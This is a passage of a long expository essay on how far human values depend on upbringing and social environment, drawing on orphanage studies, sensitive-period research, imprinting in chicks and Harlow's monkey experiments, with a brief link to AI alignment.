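# How far human values depend on upbringing, attachment and social environment

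## What does it mean for values to depend on upbringing?

Humans are born with a set of drives and spend most of their first two decades growing up among other people. By adulthood, most of them care about many things that mean nothing to a newborn, such as a friend's troubles, fairness, their reputation, and perhaps a country or a god. Philosophers have long asked how much of this comes from upbringing and how much would have developed anyway. Researchers in developmental psychology, child psychiatry and behavioural genetics now study the question too. More recently it has come up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the ends people actually want.

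### Values, drives and upbringing

A person's values are the things they care about for their own sake and act on. For example, two people might both return a lost wallet, one because they value the welfare of its frantic owner and the other because they value the reward money. Psychologists who measure values use a slightly different definition. *Value incoherence precedes value change*, a 2024 study of children and adolescents, describes personal values as abstract motivational goals that people see as worth pursuing, such as caring for others or success. Children can report their values coherently from about the age of five if the questionnaire depicts other children acting on different values. Such questionnaires record what people think is important, so researchers need separate evidence to tell whether people also act on it.

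Researchers disagree about where values end and personality begins. Kind people usually also think kindness is important, and some psychologists regard values as little more than expressions of basic traits. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024) defends the distinction but acknowledges some evidence for this view, since traits predict later values better than values predict later traits. The disagreement makes little difference to the question of upbringing. If a childhood without affection produced adults who were indifferent to other people, it would hardly matter whether psychologists called that indifference a trait or a value.

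An innate drive is an inborn mechanism that makes some situations rewarding or aversive before any learning about them. Pain and suffocation, for example, are bad from the first day. Some drives are social, but they are much cruder than adult values. A newborn has no concept of a promise or of a particular friend, so no innate drive can be aimed at keeping promises or at that friend's happiness. Learning has to connect the drives to these values. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this in machine learning terms: evolution may have given the brain many specific training signals, which lead an animal to learn exactly what it needs for its own way of life.

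Upbringing covers everything that other people supply while a child grows up. Parents provide much of it, but so do siblings, schoolmates, neighbours, priests and storytellers. Because upbringing is much broader than parenting, evidence that parents matter little does not by itself show that upbringing matters little.

Alignment researchers care about this because human values may come from simple drives plus learning. If they do, one way to get an AI with humanlike values would be to copy the drives, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed. But the same drives might lead to quite different values in a learner with different experience, or to values that nobody would recognise as normal human ones, and an AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Copying the drives may therefore not be enough. How worrying this is depends on how much experience shapes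 human values, which people have long studied for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Caring is not the same as coping

Most of the studies did not measure values. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, for example, was a trial that moved young children from Romanian orphanages into foster homes. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) lists the outcomes for which the child's age at the move seemed to matter. The list includes language, reading, IQ, attachment, repetitive movements, the brain's electrical activity, stress responses and social skills, but no values. A separate study has followed Romanian children adopted by British families. Its latest report, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (February 2026), covers autism, ADHD, unusual readiness to go off with strangers,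 and cognitive impairment.

These things matter enormously to the children, but they are compatible with ordinary values. A boy who cannot work out why his sister is crying may do nothing for her, then be sorry once somebody explains. Depression can stop a father from playing with children he loves. Conversely, a clever, cheerful man with excellent manners may care only about himself.

The best evidence that caring about others is separate from understanding them comes from an experiment with 96 boys aged 9 to 16. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 21 boys with psychopathic tendencies, 21 with autism, 23 with conduct problems alone and 31 from ordinary schools. Boys counted as having psychopathic tendencies if they had conduct problems and their teachers rated them high on callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling). The boys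 imagined acting aggressively towards another boy and rated how much they would care about various results, including the other boy feeling bad. They also followed a picture story in which a boy hides some chocolate while a girl secretly watches, and said where the boy thinks she will look for it.

The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported caring less about their victims than the comparison boys did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in working out what other people think. The autistic boys had trouble working out what other people think but reported normal concern for victims. Boys with conduct problems alone did not differ from the comparison boys in either respect. The differences remained after adjusting for IQ, which averaged 87 in the boys with psychopathic tendencies and about 100 in the comparison boys.

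Part of this result comes from how Jones and colleagues formed the groups. Teachers had already rated the first group as uncaring, so it is not very surprising that these boys said they cared less. But the selection does not explain the findings that matter here, which are that these boys understood other people normally and that the autistic boys cared normally. With groups of 21, though, the study could have missed a modest weakness in understanding. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a 2024 systematic review, describes the same contrast between trouble understanding others' feelings in autism and trouble sharing them in psychopathy. So a study finding that neglected children have lower IQs or odd manners with strangers does not by itself show that their values changed.

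### Four claims

"Values depend on upbringing" can mean at least four things.

- Need: children must have some social input to develop normal values at all. A girl who grows up with her grandmother and a boy who grows up with two fathers both come to care about other people; on this claim, a child who grew up with nobody would not.
- Content: the input decides which values develop. One child comes to think that eating pork is a sin, and the child next door, from a family of another faith, does not.
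- Home differences: differences between ordinary homes explain differences between adults. If one couple treats every fib as a serious matter and the couple across the street laughs fibs off, then the first couple's children should still be the more honest ones at forty.
- Timing: the input must come at a certain age. A boy who joins his first steady family at ten would never come to care about its members as his sister does, who joined it as a baby.

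Biologists call an input permissive if a trait needs it in order to develop at all, and instructive if it determines which form the trait takes. The terms go back to embryology, and Calcott's *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* retells the episode that showed why the distinction matters. A signal from one part of an early embryo sets off the development of practically the whole organised body, including the nervous system. The signal turned out to be a simple switch, and the complexity lay elsewhere, mainly in the DNA. Many biologists had expected the signal to contain something like instructions because the result is so elaborate, and the embryologist Hans Spemann had named its source the "organizer".

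The same mistake is easy to make about children. If removing all social contact wrecked a child's concern for others, that would show that the concern needs contact, but not that contact had been teaching the child what to be concerned about.

An experimenter can test whether an input is instructive by supplying an unusual version of it and seeing whether the trait develops unusually too. Young ferrets must see moving things before cells in their visual cortex become properly selective for the direction of movement. In *An early phase of instructive plasticity*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed ferrets with no visual experience several hours of unusual moving patterns. In the most immature animals, the cells became selective for those patterns, so the experience was instructive. In animals only 1 to 10 days more mature, the same patterns just brought on the normal selectivity for direction.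 An input can evidently be instructive at one age and permissive at another, so there may also be no single answer to whether social experience is instructive or permissive for values.

### Language as a model

Language shows how the four claims can come apart, because for language the answers are fairly clear.

Language depends on upbringing in two ways. Children need a basic level of care and contact to develop a spoken language at all. According to *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language*, hearing children fail to develop one only in cases of extreme neglect or severe disability. Upbringing also determines which language they learn, so a baby in Chicago learns English and a baby in a Tseltal Maya village in southern Mexico learns Tseltal.

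Adults around the world vary widely in how much they talk to small children. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) cites a count of 605 utterances an hour directed at toddlers in Chicago, against 55 in a Yucatec Maya village. Children in both kinds of setting nevertheless seem to reach the basic language milestones at similar ages, though the evidence for that was mostly descriptive. Foushee and Srinivasan therefore tested Tseltal infants, who spend their first year or so in a sling on their mother's back and hear little speech addressed to them. Each infant saw two pictures while a caregiver named one of them. Of 21 infants, with an average age of eleven months, 17 tended to look more at a picture when it was named. Infants also recognised respectful greetings that adults exchange but never address to babies, which they can only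 have learned by overhearing.

Within one country, twin studies can estimate how much of the difference between children is associated with growing up in the same home. *The Genetic Architecture of Oral Language, Reading Fluency, and Reading Comprehension* (Tosto, Hayiou-Thomas and colleagues, 2017) summarises British data in which the shared home accounts for about 60% of the differences in language skill at ages two to four and about 20% at twelve. These are differences in things like vocabulary and grasp of metaphor. Nearly all the children become fluent speakers, so the home differences claim is close to false for plain fluency.

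Timing matters, at least for a first language. Adults can learn a second language well, even if they miss some of its sounds. But many deaf children have no full first language in early childhood, because 90 to 95% have hearing parents and many meet no sign language until long after infancy. In *Argument ordering in simple sentences*, Miles, Hatrak and colleagues (2024) studied eleven deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language, their first full language, between the ages of 9 and 21 and had used it for 8 to 35 years. Participants saw several model sentences and then described simple pictures in the same form. The late learners followed the model 31.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% for seventeen people who had signed from birth. One late learner signed the cookie first and the girl last to describe a girl eating a cookie, then used the standard order for a boy reading a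 book.

Age may not explain all of this, because most of the late learners had grown up abroad with little or no schooling, and Miles and colleagues did not match the two groups. (They do point out that people with this background estimate quantities normally, which is evidence against general damage.) Studies also differ on exactly which abilities a late start impairs. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* summarises an earlier study in which late learners understood basic word order almost perfectly but had trouble with the internal structure of signs, even after thirty years of daily use. In both studies, though, decades of practice did not make up for the late start.

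Need, content and timing hold for language, and home differences mostly do not. Other combinations are possible. Healthy gums involve only need, because they require vitamin C, but any source will do, ordinary diets all contain enough, and a dose at fifty works as well as one at five. Which side of the road people drive on involves only content, since it is the same for every household in a country and quickly relearned abroad. A liking for salt may involve only home differences, if children like salt without anyone's help, cooks who use a lot of it merely raise the amount they like, and adults can adjust to less. The antibiotic tetracycline stains teeth only if a child takes it while the teeth are forming, so its effect depends on timing, although nobody needs it to grow teeth.

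Values could follow any of these patterns, and different values could follow different ones. Values presumably differ from language, though, in that innate drives favour some over others, whereas no baby is born preferring Tseltal to English. For example, it should be much easier to teach a child to enjoy other people's company than to enjoy pain.

### Kinds of evidence

Similarities between parents and children are weak evidence for the effects of upbringing, because parents pass on genes as well as habits. Thapar and Rutter (2019), in *Do natural experiments have an important future*, give an example from medicine. Women who smoke in pregnancy more often have children with symptoms of ADHD. This link disappeared among children conceived through fertility treatment who were not genetically related to the woman who carried them, which suggests that it reflects shared genes rather than an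 effect of smoking. The link between smoking and low birth weight remained. Similarly, honest parents may have honest children because of their genes, their upbringing or both.

Researchers have five main ways around this problem, including case histories and randomised trials. Case histories of isolated children can show how a child with hardly any company develops, but not how the same child would have developed otherwise, or which of the child's misfortunes did the harm. A randomised trial can show that a change of care caused a change in the children, because chance decided who received it. For ethical reasons, researchers can assign only relief from neglect, not neglect itself. The Bucharest trial did this with 136 children, assigning some of them to foster care. It did not randomise the age at which they entered foster care, so its evidence on timing is weaker than its evidence that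 foster care helped.

A natural experiment uses events outside the researchers' control to separate the effects of children's experience from those of their own characteristics. In Romania, children entered institutions very young and almost none left before the regime fell in 1989, so their characters can hardly explain who stayed. Such events tend to be extreme, and Thapar and Rutter warn that the findings may not carry over to milder and more common deprivation. Twin and adoption studies have the opposite limitation. They can separate the influence of genes from that of homes, but only across the range of homes in the sample. If all of those homes supply something that children need, the studies will not detect that need.

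Animal experiments allow a degree of control over upbringing that would be unethical with children. Nelson and colleagues describe work in which researchers removed the mothers of infant macaques from the group one week, one month or three months after the birth. The earlier the mother was removed, the more disturbed the infant's behaviour was. Such experiments cannot show how a monkey's disturbed behaviour translates into a person's values, many of which have no counterpart in monkeys.

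Thapar and Rutter trust agreement between study designs that have different weaknesses. Such agreement is harder to find for values than for depression or IQ, because the designs mostly provide evidence on different claims. Twin and adoption studies bear on whether differences between homes lead to differences in values, while case histories and orphanage studies bear on whether children need some upbringing to develop values.

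## What does a developing brain expect from its surroundings?

An animal that needs a particular experience to develop properly is at risk, because it might not get that experience. *Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) explains why evolution could produce such animals anyway. If every kitten for millions of years has grown up seeing edges, a cat's genes need only specify the rough wiring of its visual system, and seeing edges can settle the details. The resulting cat sees better than one whose genes specified everything in advance. A kitten that never saw an edge would have poor sight for life, but such kittens were very rare until scientists began raising kittens in the dark.

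Greenough and colleagues called this experience-expectant development. It uses input that practically every member of the species gets, usually within a limited period. They contrasted it with experience-dependent development, in which the brain stores information peculiar to one individual's life, such as where the food is or which words the neighbours use. Such information can turn up at any time, so the brain must be able to store it at any age. ("Expectant" is a metaphor. A newborn kitten has no views about edges; its brain just develops in a way that goes wrong without them.)

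Social life looks like a mixture of the two. A baby can count on somebody to feed and carry it, but not on that person being cheerful, speaking Tseltal or being its mother. Greenough and colleagues classify knowledge of the social system and of particular individuals as experience-dependent. It is less clear whether social life is also partly experience-expectant, in which case a child who had nobody at all would miss something that later company could not replace.

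### The closed eye

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel provided the standard example of experience-expectant development in the 1960s, when they closed one eye of young kittens. After they reopened it, the kittens saw very badly with that eye, which had lost most of its influence over cells in the visual cortex to the other eye. Closing both eyes did much less lasting damage, so the closed eye did so badly because of competition from the open one, not disuse alone.

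A young animal's brain makes many more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, than it will keep. In a newborn monkey, nerve fibres carrying signals from the two eyes spread over the same area of the visual cortex, then compete for it. A connection seems more likely to survive if it is active, or if it fires together with the cell it connects to. With both eyes open, neither eye has the advantage, so both lose connections at about the same rate until their inputs occupy separate bands, each about 0.4 millimetres wide. If an experimenter closes one of the monkey's eyes, that eye's fibres lose more territory than usual, and the open eye's fibres keep territory they would normally have given up. The adult cortex then has wide bands for the open eye alternating with narrow bands for the closed one.

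Closing an eye has most effect in a kitten's first two months and almost none after three or four. But kittens that lived in darkness were still highly sensitive to it at six, eight or even ten months, so age alone does not set this schedule. Seeing apparently helps to end this sensitive period. Once the active connections have displaced the competing ones, later experience has little left to select from. Brain chemistry matters too. When researchers depleted the neurotransmitter norepinephrine in young cats, closing one eye no longer shifted control to the other, and putting norepinephrine back into the visual cortex restored the shift.

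When a kitten's eyes open, somewhat less than half of the cells in its primary visual cortex already respond selectively to the direction or orientation of a stimulus, so the young brain is not a blank slate. But experience can still make it develop in unusual ways. Cats that grew up seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines had cells that responded best to lines near those angles, so the input was instructive, as it was in the youngest ferrets.

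Experience-dependent development seems to rely more on growing new synapses than on selecting from an early surplus. Rats that lived in groups of about a dozen, with toys that researchers changed daily, had 20 to 25% more synapses per nerve cell in part of the visual cortex than rats that lived alone in bare cages. Adult rats also grow longer nerve-cell branches in such surroundings. In another experiment, researchers surgically separated the two halves of rats' brains, then trained the rats in mazes with one eye covered. The extra branches appeared in the half that received the view of the maze, so exercise or stress hormones, which affect both halves, cannot have caused them. Values that developed in this way could form at fifteen or fifty, which might not be true of values that relied on an early surplus of synapses.

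### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Edges are not social, but faces are, and monkeys look at them constantly. Two research groups have raised monkeys that never saw one.

Sugita (2008, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*) kept infant Japanese macaques from seeing any faces for 6 to 24 months. The caregivers wore masks, and the monkeys had plenty of other things to look at (McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher, 2008, *The Cognitive and Neural Development of Face Recognition in Humans*). When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they looked at them more than at equally unfamiliar things such as cars and houses. They could also tell apart faces that differed only slightly, whether human or monkey. Each monkey then spent a month in contact with either humans or monkeys, and afterwards it could tell apart only faces of the kind it had met. Monkeys that had met humans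 first still could not tell monkey faces apart after eleven months in a cage with ten other monkeys. Sugita concluded that monkeys can process faces before they have seen any, and that a sensitive period then narrows this ability.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about what is inborn. They raised three rhesus macaques without faces, in the care of staff who wore welders' masks, and compared them with four ordinary macaques. Their main interest was in face patches, small areas of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. These are absent at birth and emerge over the first five or six months. (*Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed this in four normally raised infants, two of which the researchers scanned repeatedly from the age of ten days until after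 their second birthday.)

The three deprived monkeys had weak face patches or none, and the weak patches changed location from one scan to the next. But they still had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their hand areas were on average larger than those of the ordinary monkeys. When Arcaro and colleagues tracked the monkeys' gaze over 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four ordinary monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The researchers argued that even the habit of looking at faces must therefore be learned.

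The two experiments are more compatible than they seem. A monkey could be born with a crude attraction to faces but no face patches, then develop the patches by looking at faces. Humans may start out the same way. McKone and colleagues describe studies in which newborns with a median age of nine minutes followed a face-like pattern further than a scrambled one, and cite evidence that this tendency depends on structures beneath the cortex. In *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe (2018) suggest that face areas originate partly in social interaction, and point to a region at the front of the brain that responds to positive interactions.

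The results on looking do conflict, though. Arcaro and colleagues point out that Sugita's deprived monkeys showed no statistically significant preference for faces or ability to tell them apart. This weakens Sugita's case, but with only a handful of monkeys, a real preference can easily miss significance. Sugita's monkeys also chose between faces and objects that they had never seen, whereas the monkeys in the other experiment chose between faces and hands, which they had seen every day of their lives during feeding and play. A mild inborn interest in faces could lead monkeys to prefer faces to unfamiliar objects but not to hands.

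Sugita's monkeys still seemed interested in faces after at least six months without seeing any, whereas Arcaro and colleagues started showing faces to their deprived rhesus macaques at about three months. This makes it less likely that the rhesus macaques were born with an interest in faces that faded for lack of use, though the two species may differ. But *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, cites a study of three-week-old rhesus macaques with no experience of faces that also supports a coarse inborn representation. Both species are probably born with a weak attraction to roughly face-like things, and experience builds the rest.

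According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the deprived monkeys' face areas never became as strong as those of normally raised animals, even after later exposure to faces. A sensitive period may have closed, or the monkeys may have gone on paying more attention to other things. Despite missing this expected experience, they did well socially. They were lively and curious throughout, and they fitted in normally when they moved in with other young monkeys. Seeing faces probably does help social development, since infant monkeys that get more face-to-face interaction in their first month show more social interest at two and five months. But staff had handled and played with the three deprived monkeys several times a day, so they had company even though they saw no faces.

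### What human children could count on

The psychoanalyst Heinz Hartmann introduced the phrase "average expectable environment" in 1939 for the conditions a normal newborn is already adapted to. The psychologist Sandra Scarr later used the idea to argue that most ordinary homes are good enough. Nobody has a complete list of what this environment contains for humans, but we can safely include light, gravity, people talking, and at least one person who provides food, warmth and protection. A human baby can neither feed itself nor cling to its mother as a monkey can, so somebody must have looked after every one of our ancestors. Humans have lived by hunting and gathering for roughly 95% of our species' history. In many hunter-gatherer societies, several people besides the parents help look after a child, and the child also learns a great deal from other children of various ages.

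The historical record does not support adding safety, good food and devoted attention to the list of things a developing brain expects. Surveys by Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, mainly of small-scale and historical societies, suggest that before agriculture more than a quarter of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before puberty. In rich industrial countries today, less than 1% of children die that young. A prehistoric child with four siblings would on average have seen nearly two of them die young. Some influential theories in developmental and clinical psychology nevertheless assume, at least implicitly, that children evolved to expect safer conditions: they treat a child's response to chronic danger as a breakdown, because they hold that the human stress system evolved for brief emergencies.

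Conditions also varied greatly between societies and within them over time. Some groups were peaceful and shared food, while others went through famine or war. The expectable environment is therefore better understood as a range of conditions than as a single typical childhood. If children could be born anywhere in that range, natural selection should have favoured those who could adjust to whatever they found. A boy in a violent district who grows up wary and quick to anger may be developing much as children do in dangerous places.

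Modern Western childhood may be near the edge of the range of human childhoods. Hunter-gatherers generally respond quickly when a baby wants to nurse, but they expect children to fit in with adult life, and older children may help find food and look after younger ones. A family that plans its weekends around a toddler's preferences is historically unusual. That does not make it bad for the toddler, since how common an experience was in the past does not determine whether it is good for people. Losing an infant, for example, was common for much of history.

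Most of the direct evidence comes from fairly recent societies, which may differ from those of 50,000 years ago. The argument also shows only that danger, hunger and loss were common, not that children commonly grew up without a regular caregiver. A baby whom nobody looked after would have died. For the orphanage studies, this means that a poor and violent family probably falls within the human range, but a ward where a few overworked nurses tend rows of cots probably does not.

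### Why sensitive periods might evolve

Competition between synapses explains how a sensitive period can close, but not why selection has not produced animals that stay equally open to experience throughout life. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (Fawcett and Frankenhuis, 2015) relates the answer to how uncertain an animal is about its environment and how informative its experiences are.

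Suppose that a young animal is equally likely to be born somewhere safe or somewhere dangerous, and that each cue it receives is right 80% of the time. One sign of danger raises the probability that the place is dangerous from 50% to 80%. A second independent sign raises it to about 94%, and a third to about 98%. The first sign therefore adds 30 percentage points, while the third adds only about four. If staying responsive has any drawback, selection will eventually favour animals that stop responding to further cues.

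Modellers specify an environment and calculate which way of developing leaves the most offspring. They don't assume a sensitive period at the start, and one may or may not emerge. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* stresses that the most successful way of developing need not benefit every individual who has it. An animal that meets misleading cues early on may be stuck for life with a body or habits that don't suit its surroundings, even though the same way of developing serves most of its relatives well.

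In early models, either the environment stayed the same while an animal grew up or the animal could change its traits instantly. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022), in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, instead modelled animals that build their traits gradually while the environment changes. Sensitive periods still evolved, but critical periods, outside which experience has no effect, did not. This makes sense because information goes out of date in a changing environment, and an animal that can no longer respond to new information would be poorly adapted to current conditions.

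Sensitive periods need not come early, either. In an earlier paper, *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021) let cues become more or less informative with age to find out when selection would favour later sensitive periods, such as in adolescence. For example, the behaviour of a child's peers may be a better guide at fourteen than at four to the adult society the child will join. If so, selection could favour being especially impressionable at fourteen, and some values might form then rather than in infancy.

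These models show only what could evolve, and they fit some cases better than others. A young animal may not know whether its surroundings are dangerous, but there was never any doubt that a kitten would see edges. The kitten's uncertainty concerns details that genes cannot specify exactly, such as how the views from its two eyes line up. If human children have a sensitive period for social contact, it could resemble either case. They might need early contact to complete a basic capacity for relationships, or they might use it to estimate how far people can be trusted.

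### Is there a sensitive period for human social life?

The clearest human evidence concerns perception. McKone and colleagues describe experiments in which six-month-olds could tell individual monkeys apart but nine-month-olds could not. White babies in the north of England recognised individual white, African and Asian faces at three months, but could no longer do this with African faces by six months or with Asian faces by nine. Babies similarly gradually stop hearing speech distinctions that their own language does not use.

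But the period for faces does not close completely. Koreans adopted by French-speaking families between the ages of three and nine were better as adults at remembering white faces than Korean ones. *Is Visual Perceptual Narrowing an Obligatory Developmental Process?* also cites recent findings that cast doubt on how general the narrowing is. Early loss of vision may do more lasting harm than a lack of variety in the faces a child sees. *Psychophysical assessment of face perception deficits in adults with amblyopia* (2025) reviews evidence that people who lacked normal sight in one eye early in life later have trouble judging facial features and the distances between them.

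None of this establishes a sensitive period for relationships, let alone for caring about others, since a person can be bad at recognizing faces and still be a devoted friend. The evidence on relationships comes mostly from children who left institutions at different ages. Romanian children whom British families adopted before about six months of age mostly did well, and in Bucharest, the age at which children left seemed to matter for attachment and social skills, among other outcomes. A sensitive period would explain this, but so would the total amount of neglect. Nearly all of these children had entered their institutions as babies, so those who left later had also been neglected for longer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need children whose neglect lasted equally long but began at different ages.

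## How does an innate drive find its target?

A newly hatched chick needs to stay close to its mother, but its genes can't specify exactly what she looks like. They can give the chick a drive to stay near something and make some things more attractive to it than others. The chick has to learn the rest from whatever it meets, so an inborn drive can have a learned target. Monkeys, finches and rats acquire some of their social preferences in a similar way. These animals offer a simple model of how innate drives might lead to values that genes don't specify.

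### Chicks that follow a red box

Konrad Lorenz made this kind of learning famous, although *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* credits Douglas Spalding with first describing it in the nineteenth century. Lorenz hatched geese in an incubator, and *Attraction to Motion* (2005) recounts that they attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching. For some, this was Lorenz's boots.

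*Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) defines filial imprinting as the process that limits a young animal's social behaviour to a particular object or class of objects, so following something is not enough to count. At first a chick will approach almost anything conspicuous. After an hour or two with one object, it stays close to that object, twitters softly beside it and avoids unfamiliar things. If someone takes the object away, the chick becomes restless and calls shrilly. The object need not provide food or warmth, and researchers have imprinted chicks on boxes, cylinders and coloured balls.

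*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and then chose between a rotating red box and a rotating blue cylinder. The next day, each chick spent two hours with the object it had liked less. Researchers scored the share of each chick's approach activity directed at that object, with 50 meaning no preference and 100 meaning the chick approached only that object. The average score rose from 39.8 to 73.0. The first average had to be below 50 because it measured preference for the object each chick had liked less, but chance alone would have raised it only to about 50.

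In an experiment by Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn, day-old chicks saw a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, a rotating red box or only white light. Chicks that saw an object came to prefer it. But between two hours and a day after training, all three groups also shifted towards the fowl, including the chicks trained on the box. The effect of training stayed the same size throughout, so something besides learning also seemed to be influencing the chicks' preferences.

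This second influence depends on experience, but not on seeing a hen. Chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator do not develop the preference for the fowl. Two hours in a running wheel between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching are enough to bring it on, even in darkness. Running in the dark lets the preference develop but cannot teach a chick what a hen looks like, so its effect is permissive. Time with the red box is instructive, because a chick that spends the same time with a blue cylinder comes to prefer the cylinder.

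The inborn preference is also very crude. When Johnson and Horn gave chicks a choice between an intact stuffed fowl and various damaged ones, a head and neck alone attracted them as much as the whole bird. So did a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) reports a similar result for movement. The researchers tested 765 chicks that had hatched in darkness, each for six minutes in a runway with a screen at either end. The screens showed 13 moving dots. Chicks preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen to dots that moved at random or rotated as a rigid shape. But they did not prefer the hen to a walking cat, or to a scrambled hen whose dots moved normally but from the wrong positions. Each comparison involved about 95 chicks, so a strong preference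 for hens would probably have shown up.

Horn, Bolhuis and Johnson concluded that the chick relies on two separate processes. A crude inborn preference draws it towards things that have heads or move like animals, and a learning process then stores the features of the particular thing it finds. A newly hatched chick is much more likely to meet a hen than a polecat, so the first process does not need to be precise. John Morton and Johnson later proposed the same two steps for human babies, which would explain why newborns follow face-like patterns before they can recognise anyone.

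Brain damage provides evidence that the inborn preference and imprinting are separate processes. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes what happens when researchers destroy a small region of the chick forebrain that stores what chicks learn through imprinting. The damage eliminated learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only partly removed preferences for a stuffed fowl. The inborn preference also does not stop chicks from learning about other things, since chicks that had already developed it could still imprint on a red box.

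### How far imprinting can be reversed

Lorenz thought imprinting could happen only in a short period after hatching and could never be undone. Some early results fitted this view. In one study, ducklings responded most readily at about 15 hours old and hardly at all at 30 hours. But other researchers got chicks as old as ten days to start following an object that moved and made sounds.

The sensitive period seems to end largely because of imprinting itself. Once a bird can tell a familiar object from a strange one, it avoids the strange one and so has little chance to become attached to it. *Imprinting and Attachment* stresses that the bird has not finished learning at this point. Ducklings kept in diffuse light, with no patterns to look at, stayed responsive for longer, much as kittens kept in darkness stayed sensitive to having an eye closed. The period probably has some built-in limit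 too. Thyroid hormones help to control it in chicks, but extra doses cannot extend it beyond about ten days.

Researchers can reverse a chick's preference by housing it with only a new object. Chicks that lived with a ball of one colour for three days, then a ball of another colour for three days, ended up preferring the second. But they still remembered the first. In a later experiment with two very different objects, chicks spent three days with one, three with the other and three with both, and their original preference came back.

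How stable the attachment is depends on the object. Chicks that had first met a toy windmill later became attached to a moving cup, but chicks that had first met a live hen did not. A preference for a particular hen can still change. Chicks that spent three days with one hen and then three with another came to prefer the second, and the preference for a familiar hen disappeared after four hours away from her. The chicks apparently kept a preference for hens over cups, which is supported by the inborn attraction to heads and necks. Longer exposure also makes the attachment more stable. Two days later, chicks that had spent 15 minutes with an object preferred it as strongly as chicks that had spent an hour with it, but their preference was easier to weaken by showing them something else.

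### Monkeys and their cloth mothers

In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) gave eight newborn rhesus monkeys access to two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft terry cloth. Four monkeys got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth mother. Over 165 days, both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. This counted against the view, held by most psychologists in the 1950s, that a baby comes to love its mother because it associates her with food and other relief from discomfort. The monkeys fed by the wire mother even spent less time on her as they got older, although they had had more chances to associate her with milk.

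The monkeys seemed to seek safety from the cloth mother, not just a soft surface. When a mechanical teddy bear frightened them, they ran to her, clung to her, and then turned to look at the bear. In a strange room they used her as a base for exploring. If she was missing, they often crouched and screamed, and a cloth diaper did not calm them.

In another test, monkeys in a box could open a window to look at different things. Those that had lived with both a cloth mother and a wire mother were as interested in the cloth mother as in another monkey, and no more interested in the wire mother than in an empty box. Monkeys that had lived with neither were no more interested in the cloth mother than in the wire one. The monkeys could not feel the cloth through the window, so those that had lived with both mothers must have learned to value the sight of the cloth one. Their liking for soft contact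 was presumably inborn, but it had led them to become attached to a particular object.

Timing may also matter. Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* describes four monkeys that had no physical contact with other monkeys or with artificial mothers for their first eight months. Once given artificial mothers, they came to prefer the cloth one and spent eight to ten hours a day with her, little more than half as long as monkeys raised with her from birth. They also lost interest quickly after a separation, whereas the others remained attached after 18 months apart. With only four monkeys, all of them isolated, it is hard to tell whether they had missed a sensitive period for attachment or suffered more general damage.

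### Learning whom to court

Early company also affects whom many birds court as adults. This is called sexual imprinting, and it is distinct from filial imprinting. In one experiment, male chicks lived with an artificial object during roughly their first, second or third fortnight. The first two groups became attached to it as chicks but had no sexual preference for it at five months. The third group showed no such attachment as chicks but later strongly preferred to court it. The two kinds of imprinting evidently occurred at different ages.

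Researchers often study sexual imprinting by cross-fostering, in which parents of one species raise young of another. Male zebra finches that spent their first 40 days with Bengalese finch parents later directed most of their courtship song at Bengalese finch females. Living with a zebra finch female for three months changed this preference, but not in males that had first been through a series of courtship tests. Courting seems to have consolidated what those males had learned as chicks.

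The results of this learning can look like instinct. When a zebra finch and a Bengalese finch raised young zebra finches together, the young males grew up to prefer their own species, which looked like evidence of an inborn bias. Carel ten Cate then watched the families and found that the zebra finch parent interacted with the young much more than the Bengalese finch did. When he reduced this contact, for example by putting the zebra finch parent behind wire mesh, the males' preferences shifted towards Bengalese finches.

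Mammals can learn their sexual preferences too, and these preferences can last longer in one sex than in the other. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports on sheep raised by goats and goats raised by sheep. As adults, both sexes preferred mates of the foster mother's species. The animals then lived for three years only with their own species. The males' preferences hardly changed, but within one or two years the females wanted to mate only with their own kind. The fostered animals also played and groomed like their foster species, while their climbing, aggression and calls stayed typical of their own, so upbringing can change some behaviours without changing others.

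### Which strangers a rat will help

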